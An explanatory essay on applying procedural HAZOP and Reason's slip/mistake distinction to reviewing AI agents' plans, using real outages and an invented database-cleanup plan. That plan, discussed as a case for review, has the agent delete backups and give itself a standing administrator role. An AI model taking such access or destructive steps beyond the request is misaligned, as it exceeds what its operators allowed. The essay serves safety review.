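# Reviewing a Procedure for Hazards When the Procedure Itself May Be Wrong

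## Bad plans and badly executed plans

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of people who know a system review it part by part, using short prompts called guide words to think of ways it could depart from its design and do harm. The usual reference is the International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016). Procedural HAZOP applies the same kind of prompt to the steps of a written procedure.

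Such a review mostly finds errors in execution, such as a skipped or late step. But a procedure can also do harm when everyone follows it exactly, because the procedure itself is wrong. This is a greater concern when an AI system writes the procedure. A factory's operating instructions have usually been used and corrected for years, whereas an AI system may write a plan in seconds, for one occasion, and nobody has run it before. Two outages at software companies, neither involving AI, illustrate the difference between a bad plan and a badly executed one.

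### Two outages

On the morning of 28 February 2017, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS) were investigating why the billing system for its cloud storage service, S3, was running slowly. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), a member of the S3 team following an established playbook ran a command at 9:37 a.m. Pacific time to take a small number of servers out of service. The engineer entered one of the inputs incorrectly, and the command removed a larger set. Some of those servers supported the index that records the location of every object stored in the region, and others supported the system that allocates space for new objects. Both systems needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 did not work normally again until 1:54 p.m. CBS News' *Amazon Web Services outage causes widespread internet problems* reported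 that thousands of websites and apps had problems in the meantime.

AWS blamed the incorrect input and the tool, which let an operator remove too much capacity too quickly. The company changed the tool to remove capacity more slowly and to block any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum. If the engineer had typed what the playbook called for, the command would have removed a few servers and S3 would presumably have kept running.

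The outage at Atlassian, which makes the project-tracking software Jira, was the opposite case. Atlassian had built an app called Insight into one of its main products and wanted to delete the old standalone version from its customers' sites, which hold their Atlassian products, users and data. One team requested the deletion and another ran it with an existing script. The requesting team should have supplied the app's identifiers, but it supplied those of the whole sites where the app was installed (Atlassian, 2022). The deletion interface accepted either kind of identifier and gave no warning. On 5 April 2022, between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Some customers waited up to 14 days for their sites to be restored.

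Atlassian had checked the script more than once before that run. Colleagues reviewed which endpoint it called (the address in the interface that receives a request) and how it called it, but they did not look up what the identifiers referred to. A test in the staging environment, where engineers try changes out before touching the live system, could not have caught the fault, because the identifiers did not exist there. The team then ran the script on 30 live sites, and it removed only the app. The identifiers for those sites were correct because they dated from before the misunderstanding between the two teams, so the trial did not test the list used in the main run. Monitoring raised no alert during the main run because the deletions went through a standard workflow. The first support ticket came from a customer at 07:46, while the script was still running.

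Asking what would happen if the operator skipped a line of the script, or ran it twice, would not have led a reviewer to the list.

### Mistakes, slips and lapses

The usual terms for this difference come from the psychologist James Reason. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008), a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he sorts errors by whether the person meant to act and, if so, whether the actions went as planned. If they did not, the error is a slip (the action came out wrong) or a lapse (the person forgot something). If the actions went as planned but missed the desired outcome, the error is likely to be a mistake, and the fault lies in the plan. In his medical examples, a physician who writes 5 milligrams for 0.5 has made a slip, and a nurse who gives a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney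 trouble has made a mistake, as has a junior doctor who makes no adjustment because he doesn't know that kidney disease calls for one.

Reason's 1990 definitions, quoted in the University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* course, treat the two kinds of failure as independent. Slips and lapses are failures of execution or memory, whether or not the plan was adequate. Mistakes are failures of judgement in "the selection of an objective" or in working out how to achieve it, even if the actions go to plan.

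Medicine adopted this distinction. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) defines error as either the failure of a planned action to go as intended (an error of execution) or "the use of a wrong plan to achieve an aim" (an error of planning). A comparison of definitions, *What do family physicians consider an error?*, found that this was the most common definition in the medical literature. It also states that Reason originally used "error" only for failures of execution. That does not match his 1990 definition, which covers any planned sequence that fails to reach its intended outcome for reasons other than chance, and which includes mistakes, his term for failures of planning. Because "error" can mean either kind of failure, someone who reads that "human error" caused an accident cannot tell from the term alone whether the plan was wrong or someone carried it out badly.

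Reason's terms describe a person's thinking, but a reviewer works from a document and needs terms that apply to documents. The *planner* is whoever or whatever writes the plan, and the *executor* is whoever or whatever carries it out. A *plan flaw* is a defect that causes harm, or makes the plan miss its aim, even when the executor follows every step as written. An *execution error* is a departure from a step as written.

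These terms do not correspond one to one with Reason's. The physician who wrote 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 made a slip. For the nurse who then gives 5 milligrams as prescribed, that error is a flaw in the plan, and giving the dose carefully does not correct it. Similarly, the error in Atlassian's list began as a misunderstanding between two teams and was part of the plan by the time the script ran.

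That last point is disputable, because the list was not the only thing wrong. Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, wrote during the outage that the script could either mark data for deletion, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently when compliance rules required that. TechRadar's *Atlassian reveals more on huge outage* (2022) quotes his conclusion that the script ran with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs", and iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* also treats the mode as a separate mistake. The company's later review lists two problems, the identifiers and the missing warning, but not the mode. If the operator chose permanent deletion where the plan called for marking, that was an execution error in addition to the flaw in the plan, and it removed the recoverability that marking would have preserved.

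Viswanath had also referred to a "faulty script". A customer objected in a reply to the updates that Stephen Deasy (2022), the head of engineering, was posting on the company's forum. The customer argued that the script had run its instructions correctly, but that somebody had given it the wrong instructions and nobody else had verified the action before it ran on live systems.

Who is right depends on what counts as the plan. If the plan was the request, "delete the old app from these sites", then whoever gave the script the site identifiers departed from it. If the plan was the script together with its list, the machine carried it out exactly. A reviewer does better to treat the script and the list as one plan, because the executor will act on both. The plan then includes its inputs and settings, so a reviewer who approves the command without the list has approved only part of the plan.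 The AWS input is still an execution error under this definition, because the engineer typed it while carrying out the procedure.

### The four combinations

A plan may be sound or flawed, and the executor may follow it or depart from it, which gives four combinations. Reason makes finer distinctions in another chapter of the same book, *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*. He identifies twelve varieties of behaviour by asking whether a rule was good, bad or absent, whether people followed it, and what they got out of following or breaking it. Leaving out the motives and the absent rules reduces the twelve to the same four combinations.

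| | Executor follows the plan | Executor departs from the plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Sound plan** | The intended result: Atlassian's first 30 sites | Harm from an execution error: the AWS outage |
| **Flawed plan** | Harm from the plan itself: Atlassian's 883 sites | Harm from both (Chernobyl), or a rescue (the Piper Alpha divers) |

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. After an explosion in the gas line on 6 July 1988, the emergency procedure required everyone to muster in the galley area, towards the top of the platform. This area was directly in the path of a fireball that erupted more than an hour later, and most of those who obeyed the procedure died. The survivors included divers who disobeyed it, went down to the bottom of the platform and used a rope and a ladder to reach a rescue boat. Reason calls obeying the procedure in this case "mistaken compliance" and the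 divers' disobedience a "correct violation".

At Chernobyl in 1986, a flawed plan was badly executed, and nobody corrected the problems. The planners of a safety device test made mistakes, and their plan called for disconnecting the emergency core cooling system. An operator then let the reactor's power fall below the required level, which was a slip. After that, the crew shut down one safety system after another, hoping to finish the test, apparently without understanding the reactor's physics.

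The operators at Chernobyl departed from procedure as boldly as the divers did, but they did not understand the danger accurately. Reason holds that an action's correctness depends on this understanding, whether or not the action follows procedure. An executor can correct a bad plan only if it detects the problem in time and has some freedom to stop or do something else. Atlassian's script had no way to detect a problem, and it processed 883 entries in 23 minutes.

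People often correct bad procedures themselves. Reason cites a survey of a large petrochemical plant in the north-west of England in which 56 per cent of operators and 51 per cent of managers used informal instructions written by the workforce. One reason petrochemical workers gave for not following the official procedure was that the job would not get done if they followed it to the letter. Such corrections can be dangerous. British Rail forbade shunters to stay between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together, but some couplings were too short to reach except at the moment when the buffers were squeezed. The easiest way to do the job was to break the rule, and in British Rail's last days an unacceptable number of shunters died each year, trapped between the buffers. Informal corrections also hide the procedure's flaws. If skilled people quietly correct a procedure every time they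 use it, it builds up a record of success, but that record is little help in predicting what will happen when the next person follows it literally.

Luck can also hide a bad plan. Reason remarks that good luck can turn "a bad plan into a silk purse". At Atlassian, if one more slip had garbled the list so that the identifiers matched nothing, no site would have been deleted and the plan might have passed for sound. Reason also concedes that in war the outcome usually settles whether a violation was correct. Nelson, for example, disregarded an order to disengage at Copenhagen and won. A reviewer sees the plan before anyone has run it, so can judge it only by its steps.

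### An AI agent's plan, and three ways it can be flawed

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model that pursues a task by using tools to run commands, query databases, edit files and send messages. Its plan is the sequence of steps it sets out to reach the result someone has asked for. The plan may be a numbered list for a person to approve, a script, or working notes that the agent revises as results come in. Often the same agent then carries out the plan, without the separate check that a nurse provides by reading a prescription before giving the dose.

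Reason's definition of a mistake separates a bad choice of objective from a bad choice of means. A reviewer has to search for wrong steps and missing steps differently, so it is useful to divide bad means into these two, which makes three kinds of plan flaw in all.

A plan is **wrong** when a step in it does harm or fails to do what the plan needs. Atlassian's list of identifiers is one example. Another is the habit of a technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster. He bent old wires back when he should have removed them.

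A plan is **incomplete** when it lacks a necessary step, check, or precondition (something that must be true before the executor can safely take a step). The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized soon after leaving the harbour. The ship relied on negative reporting, so nobody was required to tell the master that the doors were shut, and he assumed they were because he had heard nothing. An incomplete plan is easy to confuse with a skipped step, since an action does not happen in either case. Reason traces omissions to several stages, from forming the plan to monitoring its progress, and so expects them to be the most frequent type of error. But if the action was left out when the plan was formed, an executor who follows every written step will still omit it.

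A plan is **aimed at another goal** when its steps serve something other than what the requester wants. Such a plan is misaligned, though it may be competent in every other respect. The closest example in Reason's chapters is the British railwaymen's practice of working to rule. During disputes, train crews set out to cause disruption by following the rules and taking every break and rest period due to them. They put no passenger in danger, but by the end of the day trains stood scattered all over the country. The crews intended this result, whereas an AI system's plan can serve the wrong goal merely because the system misread the request. A reviewer doesn't need to determine the motive to see that the steps lead to something the requester didn't ask for.

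### The example plan

The following case is invented, and so are all its figures. A company keeps its customer records in PostgreSQL 18, a version of a widely used open-source database system. The database sits on a disk of 500 GB, of which 40 GB are free. An engineer asks an AI agent to free space without downtime. The agent proposes this plan and will carry it out itself if the engineer approves:

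1. List the tables by size.
2. Select the customers with no login for 24 months. Their records take up 60 GB of a 180 GB table.
3. Export these records to an archive.
4. Delete them from the table.
5. Delete old backups, which sit on other storage.
6. Run VACUUM FULL on the table.
7. Give the agent a standing administrator role.
8. Report the result.

Step 6 uses VACUUM FULL because deleting rows does not by itself shrink a table's file. The command compacts the table and, according to the PostgreSQL documentation, allows the unused space to return to the operating system. The procedure gives the version number to make clear which command name applies, since *Reclaiming Bloated Space*, part of interdb.jp's guide to PostgreSQL internals, covers VACUUM FULL under a newer command, REPACK.

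The agent has run nothing yet, and the engineer has to decide whether to let it.

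## What procedural HAZOP asks, and what it takes for granted

The engineer might reasonably try HAZOP on the agent's plan, since the chemical industry has long used it to review written procedures. The review team normally judges each action against the procedure as written, so the method works best when the procedure is correct.

### How the review works

Bridges and Clark (2011), of the safety consultancy Process Improvement Institute, describe the method in detail in *How to Efficiently Perform the Hazard Evaluation (PHA) Required for Non-Routine Modes*. Their paper is for plants that run continuously but depend on written procedures during start-up, shutdown and maintenance. They list 47 major accidents at processing plants, 31 of which happened during this kind of non-routine work, although most continuous plants are shut down for 5 per cent of the year or less.

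The team first agrees on the starting conditions, which are what the procedure assumes to be true when someone begins step 1. It then splits the procedure into single actions, since one written step may contain three or five, and states the intention of each. In *Risk Assessment*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Haugen and Rausand also have the team set boundary conditions for each step. Next, the team applies the guide words to each intention. The table lists the eight guide words with Bridges and Clark's meanings and applies each to step 4 of the example plan, in which the agent deletes the selected customers.

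| Guide word | Meaning | Applied to step 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing (optional) | The written procedure lacks a step or precaution before this one | Should the agent do something else before it deletes? |
| Skip | Nobody carries out the intention of the step | The records stay in the table |
| Part of | Someone carries out only a portion of the intention | The agent deletes in batches and stops after the first few |
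| More | Too much, or too fast | The agent deletes customers it never exported |
| Less | Too little, or too slowly | The deletion is still running when step 6 is due |
| Out of sequence | Too early | The agent deletes before the export has finished |
| As well as | Something else happens, or the user does something extra, besides the correct step | The agent also drops an index to save time |
| Other than (or reverse) | The wrong object, or the wrong operation on it | The agent deletes the customers who *did* log in |

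Each of these departures is a deviation. For each one that matters, the team records possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and any recommendation. For "more" in the table, the agent might run its selection once for the export and again for the deletion, and in between a few more customers might pass 24 months without a login. The company would then lose those customers' records without having archived them. The backups are a safeguard, at least until step 5. The team might recommend that the agent save one list of customers and use it for both steps.

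Bridges and Clark do not accept "operator error" as a cause. The team has to find out why someone would make the error, for example because the valves are poorly labeled or one person is doing two jobs at once. Bridges and Clark therefore want operators in the room, usually a senior one and a junior one.

A shorter version has only two prompts, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong". Bridges and Clark recommend it for less hazardous tasks, or for a leader experienced enough to make up for its weaknesses. For simple or well-understood tasks, they drop guide words and have the team ask which mistakes could lead to a serious accident. *Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA of Startup, Shutdown, and Online* (Bridges and Bridges, 2020), from the same consultancy, describes the two-prompt version as the usual choice for the most hazardous procedures and says the full list is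 rarely used. The shorter version has no separate prompt for a step missing from the procedure. Bridges and Clark mention a missing step only as one reason someone might not perform it.

Applying the full list of guide words to a short plan takes a reasonable amount of time. When Phillips rebuilt a polyethylene plant in Texas after an explosion that killed 24 people, a team applied seven guide words to about 700 steps in two and a half 40-hour weeks. At that rate, about seven steps an hour, the agent's plan would take a little over an hour.

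### The procedure as the standard

Bridges and Clark write that the purpose of the review is "to evaluate the accident scenarios if the procedures are not followed", not to make sure that the procedures are accurate and acceptable. Checking accuracy is a separate job, which American regulations require of the employer. The review is worth doing even when that check has gone well, because workers still make mistakes. Bridges and Clark estimate that a worker following a procedure makes a mistake more than once in 100 times, and that in non-routine work the rate can reach one in ten for each task.

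The method therefore needs a reasonably good procedure. Bridges and Clark tell the leader to decide first whether the procedures are ready for review, and they reserve the full step-by-step review for procedures that are more than 80 per cent accurate. If the procedures are not accurate enough, the company should write better ones as quickly as possible. In the meantime it can review the equipment and add a general prompt such as "deviations during on-line maintenance", which may find 10 per cent of the accident scenarios in non-routine work.

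The 80 per cent threshold comes from the consultancy's own practice. The paper supports it only by citing a training course the firm ran in 2003, and does not explain how to measure accuracy. For procedures meant to help reduce human error, the paper raises the threshold to 95 per cent, on the grounds that people tend to compensate for the remaining 5 per cent.

Neither figure is much use for judging an AI system's plan. If accuracy means the share of steps that are right, an eight-step plan with one disastrous step scores 87.5 per cent and qualifies for the full review. Reviewers would then examine how the executor might depart from that step.

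Other guidance has similar requirements. *HAZOP failure* (Feltoe, 2013) lists "a well reviewed design" among the requirements for a good study, and the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) puts accurate, complete and up-to-date information first among the factors that make a study effective. These documents are mainly about equipment, but a procedural HAZOP relies on the procedure in the same way that an ordinary HAZOP relies on the drawings.

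The assumption also appears in the definition of "design intent", the standard against which a team identifies deviations. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines it as the behaviour the designer wants or specifies, for properties that "ensure that the item fulfills its requirements". Under this definition, whatever the designer intended already meets the requirements. The IEC describes the examination as a deliberate search for deviations from that intent, and it allows the part examined to be a step in a procedure. It also warns that HAZOP should supplement sound design, not replace it.

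Practitioners have criticised how teams handle design intent, but on different grounds. In *HAZOP Practices to Avoid*, Primatech, another safety consultancy, objects to teams starting from a stock list of deviations such as "no flow" and "high temperature". It argues that teams will miss accident scenarios unless they first work out the intent of each part of the process. It also points out that no universal standard specifies what a statement of design intent should include.

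This is good advice when the designer was right, but Primatech still means the behaviour "as intended by the designer(s)". If an AI system misunderstood the request, a fuller statement of its intentions will describe the misunderstanding in more detail. A reviewer could learn from that statement only by comparing it with what the engineer wanted.

According to Primatech's *Comparison of First and Second Editions of HAZOP Application Guide, IEC 61882* (2017), the second edition acknowledges a related limit, which is that a study can only consider parts that appear on the design representation. For a procedure, that would be its text. The edition suggests some extra, general guide words and a final "common sense check" against a checklist, which it says can partly overcome this limit.

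### From alternatives to deviations

HAZOP grew out of critical examination, a technique that the British chemical company ICI often used in the early 1960s to scrutinise management decisions. A team doing critical examination asks a broader question than a HAZOP team does: what is a proposal meant to achieve, and what could the company do instead? According to Flavell-While's *Trevor Kletz*, a production manager named Ken Gee decided to apply the technique to the design of a new phenol plant. The work took three days a week for four months and uncovered many hazards and operating problems that nobody had foreseen.

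During this work the emphasis moved from alternatives to deviations. The Society of Chemical Industry's *Safety first* (2016) describes a team of three who started with a critical examination of the whole process and looked for possible deviations and their consequences. Haugen and Rausand date the origin of HAZOP to 1963, but Crawley's *HAZOP, Yesterday, Today, Tomorrow* (2018) dates it to 1964 and says ICI first tried the fully developed method in 1968, on a boiler plant.

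Accounts also differ on what the first studies examined. Bridges and Clark call the procedural form the oldest kind of HAZOP. But Crawley, who has co-written three editions of a standard guide to the method, says the original aim was to examine a large continuous plant in its steady state. The phenol study examined a plant's design, which supports Crawley's account.

The change made sense for a chemical plant. By the time a design is detailed enough for a HAZOP, engineers have usually compared several ways of doing the job, and reopening every choice would be slow. Current guidance also discourages the team from working out solutions during the meeting. The NSW Department of Planning tells the team to find problems, note them and move on. But with an AI system's plan, the reviewer may be the first person to consider whether there is a better way to do the job.

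### Reviews that found the procedure at fault

In practice, teams do find faulty procedures. Bridges and Clark list an error in the procedure among the reasons someone might not follow it properly. The optional guide word "missing", which dates from the early 1990s, prompts the team to discuss steps that nobody wrote down.

One company used procedural HAZOP on a system that feeds catalyst to a reactor. Operators regularly had to isolate, refill and restart the feeder. The team found that the procedure omitted the steps for closing a drain valve and later checking that it was closed. Classroom training also left out the valve. The senior operators on the team realised that a new colleague might not recognise the sound of fluid rushing backwards and might react too late to prevent dangerous pressure. The team recommended correcting the procedure, and the company eventually fitted a larger relief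 valve.

In a worked example from a refinery, the fault was in the order of the existing steps. The procedure was for a loss of cooling water in an alkylation unit, which makes a component of petrol. In step 2, operators closed the valves that feed olefins (a raw material) to the reactors, and in step 3 they stopped the pump. If the valves close first, the pump pushes against a closed line, which can damage its seal and cause a leak and a fire. The team recorded this under "step performed wrong", gave the written order as the main cause, and recommended moving step 3 ahead of step 2.

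But an operator who closed the valves first would have been following the procedure. The guide word prompted the team to mention the fault, which its members recognized only because they knew from experience that another order was better. The worksheet even lists as a safeguard that operators usually stop the pump first in practice. Nobody has such experience with a plan that an agent has just written, although a database administrator may well have it with the individual commands.

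More recent projects produced similar corrections. At an ethylene plant in Saudi Arabia, Bridges and Bridges report 42 recommendations from the review of procedures, many of them simple fixes to the order or wording of steps. At a larger olefins plant, 130 of the 282 safety recommendations came from reviewing the procedures, and the team also called for many rewrites. These are a consultancy's accounts of its own work. They do not distinguish recommendations that correct faults in the procedures from those that guard against operators' mistakes, and they cannot show how many bad steps the teams missed.

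Crawley co-wrote the third edition of the HAZOP guide (2015), which came about after a fatal accident in a batch process where a written procedure controlled the rate and order in which chemicals were added. The new edition demonstrated a HAZOP of a procedure, and one unexpected conclusion was that "the original procedure was dangerous". A HAZOP can therefore reveal that a procedure is itself dangerous. Crawley's paper does not explain what the danger was or which prompt exposed it, so it is hard to tell whether another team would have found it.

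The same paper also describes faults that HAZOP missed. In one, a refrigeration system's oil drain had a spring-loaded valve to keep air out. The spring was stronger than the pressure that was supposed to open the valve, so no oil could drain. The valve worked as specified, but Crawley's comment on another valve applies here too: "the theory was right but the specification was flawed". The symbol on the drawing did not show what kind of valve it was.

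Some guide words do cover errors in the text itself. Haugen and Rausand give an alternative list, adapted from B. Kirwan, which includes "wrong action" (the action that the procedure specifies is incorrect), "step in wrong place", "step omitted" and "unclear". These are worth adding when reviewing AI plans, but they are harder to use than the usual words. Anyone can apply "more" to a deletion and get a specific event to consider, whereas applying "wrong action" requires the team to know what the right action would have been, which they cannot learn from the plan itself.

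### Sixty-four questions about the example plan

Applying eight guide words to eight steps gives the engineer 64 questions. Many produce nothing useful. For example, the agent cannot list the tables too much, and step 1 cannot come too early. The following are worth recording.

| Step | Deviations worth recording |
|---|---|
| 1. List tables by size | *Other than*: the agent lists the tables on a different server |
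| 2. Select customers | *More*: the agent searches for 24 weeks without a login instead of 24 months |
| 3. Export records | *Part of*: the export breaks off and leaves an incomplete file |
| 4. Delete records | *Missing*: nobody has tested whether the archive can restore the records. *Out of sequence*: the agent deletes before the export ends |
| 5. Delete old backups | *More*: the agent deletes the newest backup too. *Other than*: it deletes the archive from step 3 |
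| 6. Run VACUUM FULL | *Out of sequence*: the agent runs it before the deletion, so the table barely shrinks |
| 7. Give the agent a role | *Other than*: the role goes to the wrong account |
| 8. Report the result | *Part of*: the agent reports the space it freed but not the errors |

The plan is flawed because it has no restore test. An agent that followed all eight steps perfectly would still delete the customers' records without knowing whether the archive worked. The guide word "Missing" can reveal this flaw if the team uses that optional word and somebody thinks of the test. Once the test is in the plan, another of Bridges and Clark's rules could hide a weakness in the test. They advise teams not to analyse steps that begin with words such as "check" or "verify", because these steps will appear elsewhere in the worksheet as safeguards. A test that restored one record out of thousands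 might then count as a safeguard without anyone examining it.

The deviations listed for steps 5, 6 and 7 are worth preventing, but those steps also do harm when the agent carries them out correctly. Deleting old backups removes copies that the company might need, and it frees no space on the database's disk because the backups are on other storage. VACUUM FULL locks the table while it runs, although the engineer asked for no downtime. The agent keeps the administrator role after the job is over. None of the eight words directs the team to these effects or covers a step that should not be in the plan, although one covers a step that is missing from it.

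Two of the words come close. "As well as" covers things that happen in addition to a correct step. A team could stretch it to include the lock, although the lock is part of how the command normally works, not a deviation. "Skip" is more useful. If the agent skipped step 7, the disk would have just as much free space, which should make the engineer wonder why the step is there. But in an ordinary HAZOP, a deviation without serious consequences is good news. The New South Wales guidelines say the team need not consider trivial consequences any further, so the team would probably move on to the next word.

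An experienced team member may still notice something the guide words do not cover. The IEC describes deviations as "triggering devices" for the imagination, and Crawley gives an example from the investigation of a collapsed water tank on an offshore platform. The team had tested and rejected several explanations before one guide word led a member to think about the slope of the vent line. Water had collected in the line and sealed it, so air could not enter the tank as it emptied. The layout was shown on the drawings, and nobody had departed from it. Crawley thinks a HAZOP before the accident would probably not have found the problem.

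The same could happen with step 6. A database administrator who was asked what would happen if VACUUM FULL ran too slowly would probably answer that customers could not use the system until it finished, and would then realise that this is true at any speed. Someone who did not know the command might answer that the disk would stay full a little longer.

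## Deciding whether the plan or its execution is the likelier source of harm

The engineer has limited time to review the example plan, and can spend it looking for flaws in the eight steps or for ways the agent might depart from them. The best way to divide that time depends on which kind of failure is more likely and which would do more damage. Failure counts from the nuclear industry and AI researchers can help, although few of these counts separate plan failures from execution failures the way a reviewer would.

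### Records from nuclear power

In 1985 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an American industry body, analysed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes, about two per event. SAFTENG's *INPO Study showed 92% of all root causes were man-made* gives the headline result, but a reviewer can't use that figure to decide whether the plan or its execution is the likelier source of harm, because man-made causes include both writing bad procedures and failing to follow good ones.

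The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) separates problems with a plan from problems with its execution. Under its *Coding Scheme for Human Factors*, coders assign a detailed code to each human performance problem in inspection reports and the event reports that plants file. The table lists the most relevant codes from the NRC's *Definition List for Human Factors* and shows what each would mean in a plan review.

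| Code | Problem | In a plan review |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | No procedure exists | No plan to review |
| 111 | The procedure gives too little guidance or wrong information, such as a missing step | Plan flaw |
| 112 | The content is correct, but the worker misreads it or finds it hard to follow | Execution error that the plan invites |
| 113 | The procedure rests on inadequate analysis or is out of date | Plan flaw |
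| 187 | The worker performs an action incorrectly | Execution error |
| 192 | The worker acts too early, too late or out of sequence | Execution error |
| 193 | The worker knowingly departs from the procedure | Execution error |

A reviewer could use these codes to record an agent's failures, with two changes. The first is to split code 111, which combines wrong steps with missing ones. The second is to add a code for a procedure that serves the wrong goal, because the closest existing code is 131, for incorrect directions from managers or supervisors.

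Code 185 in the NRC's own data, "procedural adherence less than adequate", is also easy to misread. Its printed definition describes people failing to catch errors through independent verification, although its name suggests that someone did not follow a procedure. Code 196 has almost the same definition.

The NRC's *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events* (2002) examined 48 events that had raised the risk of damage to a reactor core. Human performance contributed to 37 of them, and those 37 involved 270 identified human errors. Latent errors, which people make before an event and don't discover until it happens, outnumbered active errors by four to one. They occurred in every area studied, including the writing of procedures. Errors in design work appeared in 81 per cent of the events, errors in maintenance in 76 per cent, and errors in operations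 in 54 per cent.

Latent errors can be execution errors, so the four-to-one ratio is not a ratio of plan flaws to execution errors. For example, a technician might fit a valve wrongly in March without anyone noticing until a pump fails in June. The ratio does suggest that a reviewer could find much of what goes wrong before the event begins. Every event also involved several errors, so it often makes little sense to ask whether the procedure or the person was *the* cause.

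### Sound plans that agents failed to carry out

One way to isolate execution is to give an agent a plan that people have already checked. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) does this for 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop and setting it as the customer's home store. Experts had marked the points that each task must pass through. A language model turned these points into plans of about three steps each, which the researchers then corrected by hand.

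GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, then carried out the plans. It completed every step in 38.5 per cent of them and achieved the requested result in 36.4 per cent of the tasks. With human plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 29.2 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 17.3 per cent. A closer review of the plans would not have prevented most of these failures. About a third of GPT-5 nano's actions changed nothing on the page, and 32 per cent of its jumps to a web address led to a nonexistent page.

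This is the best evidence here against assuming that the plan is the likelier source of harm, but it has limits. All three models were small, and GPT-5 nano also judged whether each task had succeeded. The plans left out a lot of detail, too. For example, one step was to restrict a search to Audis made between 1992 and 2015, without specifying which menus to open or what to type. The agent had to work that out, and a mistake in doing so counted as a failure of execution.

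The example plan has the same gap. Step 4 tells the agent to delete the selected customers but does not give the database command. If the engineer approves the plan as is, a badly written command will be an execution error that the review could not have caught. If the engineer asks for the exact commands first, they become part of the plan, and someone can read them before anything runs. This moves part of the risk from execution to the plan, where it is easier to inspect.

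Aghzal and colleagues also compared GPT-5 nano's own plans with the human ones. The model left out only 4.2 per cent of the human steps, but 29.4 per cent of its own steps were surplus, meaning they matched nothing in the human plan. That share fell to 15.4 per cent when the model wrote its plans in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a formal notation for specifying what each action requires and changes. A surplus step may only waste time, but it can also do harm, as steps 5 and 7 of the example plan can.

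An earlier study, *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (Lu, Li and Huo, 2025), covers more kinds of failure. It tested three agent frameworks, each with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, on 34 tasks in web crawling, data analysis and file handling. Of the 204 runs, 104 failed. Three of the researchers read the logs and sorted the failures into 19 causes under planning, execution and response generation (the stage at which the agent reports its result). The paper doesn't give the share of failures in each phase, so we can't tell from it which phase is the likelier source of failure.

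Whether a failure lies in the plan or its execution depends heavily on how the two are defined. In one run, an agent had to count the functions described on a website. It wrote code that assumed a certain HTML tag always marked a function, although complex pages also use that tag for other things. Lu and colleagues classify this as an execution failure because it arose when the agent turned a planned task into code, but a reviewer who saw the code before it ran would call the assumption a flaw in the plan.

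### Programs that ran and did the wrong thing

*ASPERA* (Coca, Gaynor and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem of definition, though it seems to show plan flaws growing as models improve. The researchers tested models on 250 requests to an office assistant, such as rescheduling meetings and booking rooms. The model had to write a complete program for each request. The researchers ran each program in a simulated company and checked the result with a second program. OpenAI's o1 completed 80.1 per cent of the tasks, GPT-4o 45.3 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo 10.8 per cent.

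Some failed programs crashed. Others ran to the end but did the wrong thing, or handed control back to the user when they should have continued. In both the OpenAI and Gemini families, the stronger models' failures were less often crashes and more often the other two kinds. In one case, a user asked the assistant to move some conflicting meetings to the next day. The program created copies on the next day and left the originals in place.

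Coca and colleagues call the crashes "execution errors", but the computer ran those programs exactly as written, so the fault was in the program, which was the plan. The results therefore show a shift from plan flaws that stop a run to plan flaws that let it finish, not a shift from execution errors to plan flaws.

A crash makes it obvious that something is wrong, although it may leave a job half done. If a program finishes with the wrong result, the mistake may go unnoticed for weeks. A crash can also hide a flaw that would have produced a wrong result. When the researchers repaired crashed programs by hand, only about 48 per cent of GPT-4o's and 25 per cent of GPT-3.5 Turbo's then did what the user had asked. So after an agent fixes an error, a reviewer still needs to check its plan.

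A model whose failures are more often silent can still have fewer silent failures overall. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed about 89 tasks in 100, and o1 failed about 20. If a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures had been silent, it would have had about 22 silent failures per 100 tasks, more than o1 would have had even if all of its failures had been silent. A better model may give the reviewer fewer flawed plans, with the remaining flaws harder to see.

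Results from 2026 mostly confirm the pattern. *WorldBench* (2026), a September test of agents in many languages, found that wrong output was the largest type of failure for stronger models. The smallest models more often ran out of permitted steps, which accounted for up to 43 per cent of one model's failures. Unwanted changes to other data were common at every level of ability.

*Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) tests models that translate questions into interactive charts and controls, and its results allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of failure. GPT-5's code failed to produce a working interface in 20.7 per cent of attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's in 17.3 per cent. Of the interfaces that worked, between 35.5 and 81.9 per cent, depending on the model, misrepresented part of the question. Even at the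 lowest rate, GPT-5 would have produced about 28 misleading interfaces in 100 attempts, compared with 21 that visibly failed. The models were weakest at representing the objective and the constraints.

*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (October 2026) reports an extreme case. Two commercially hosted models translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, and whenever they failed, the PDDL ran cleanly but described a different problem from the one in the text. In the same study, only 39.1 per cent of failures ran to an outcome on tasks that involved finding values to satisfy a set of constraints.

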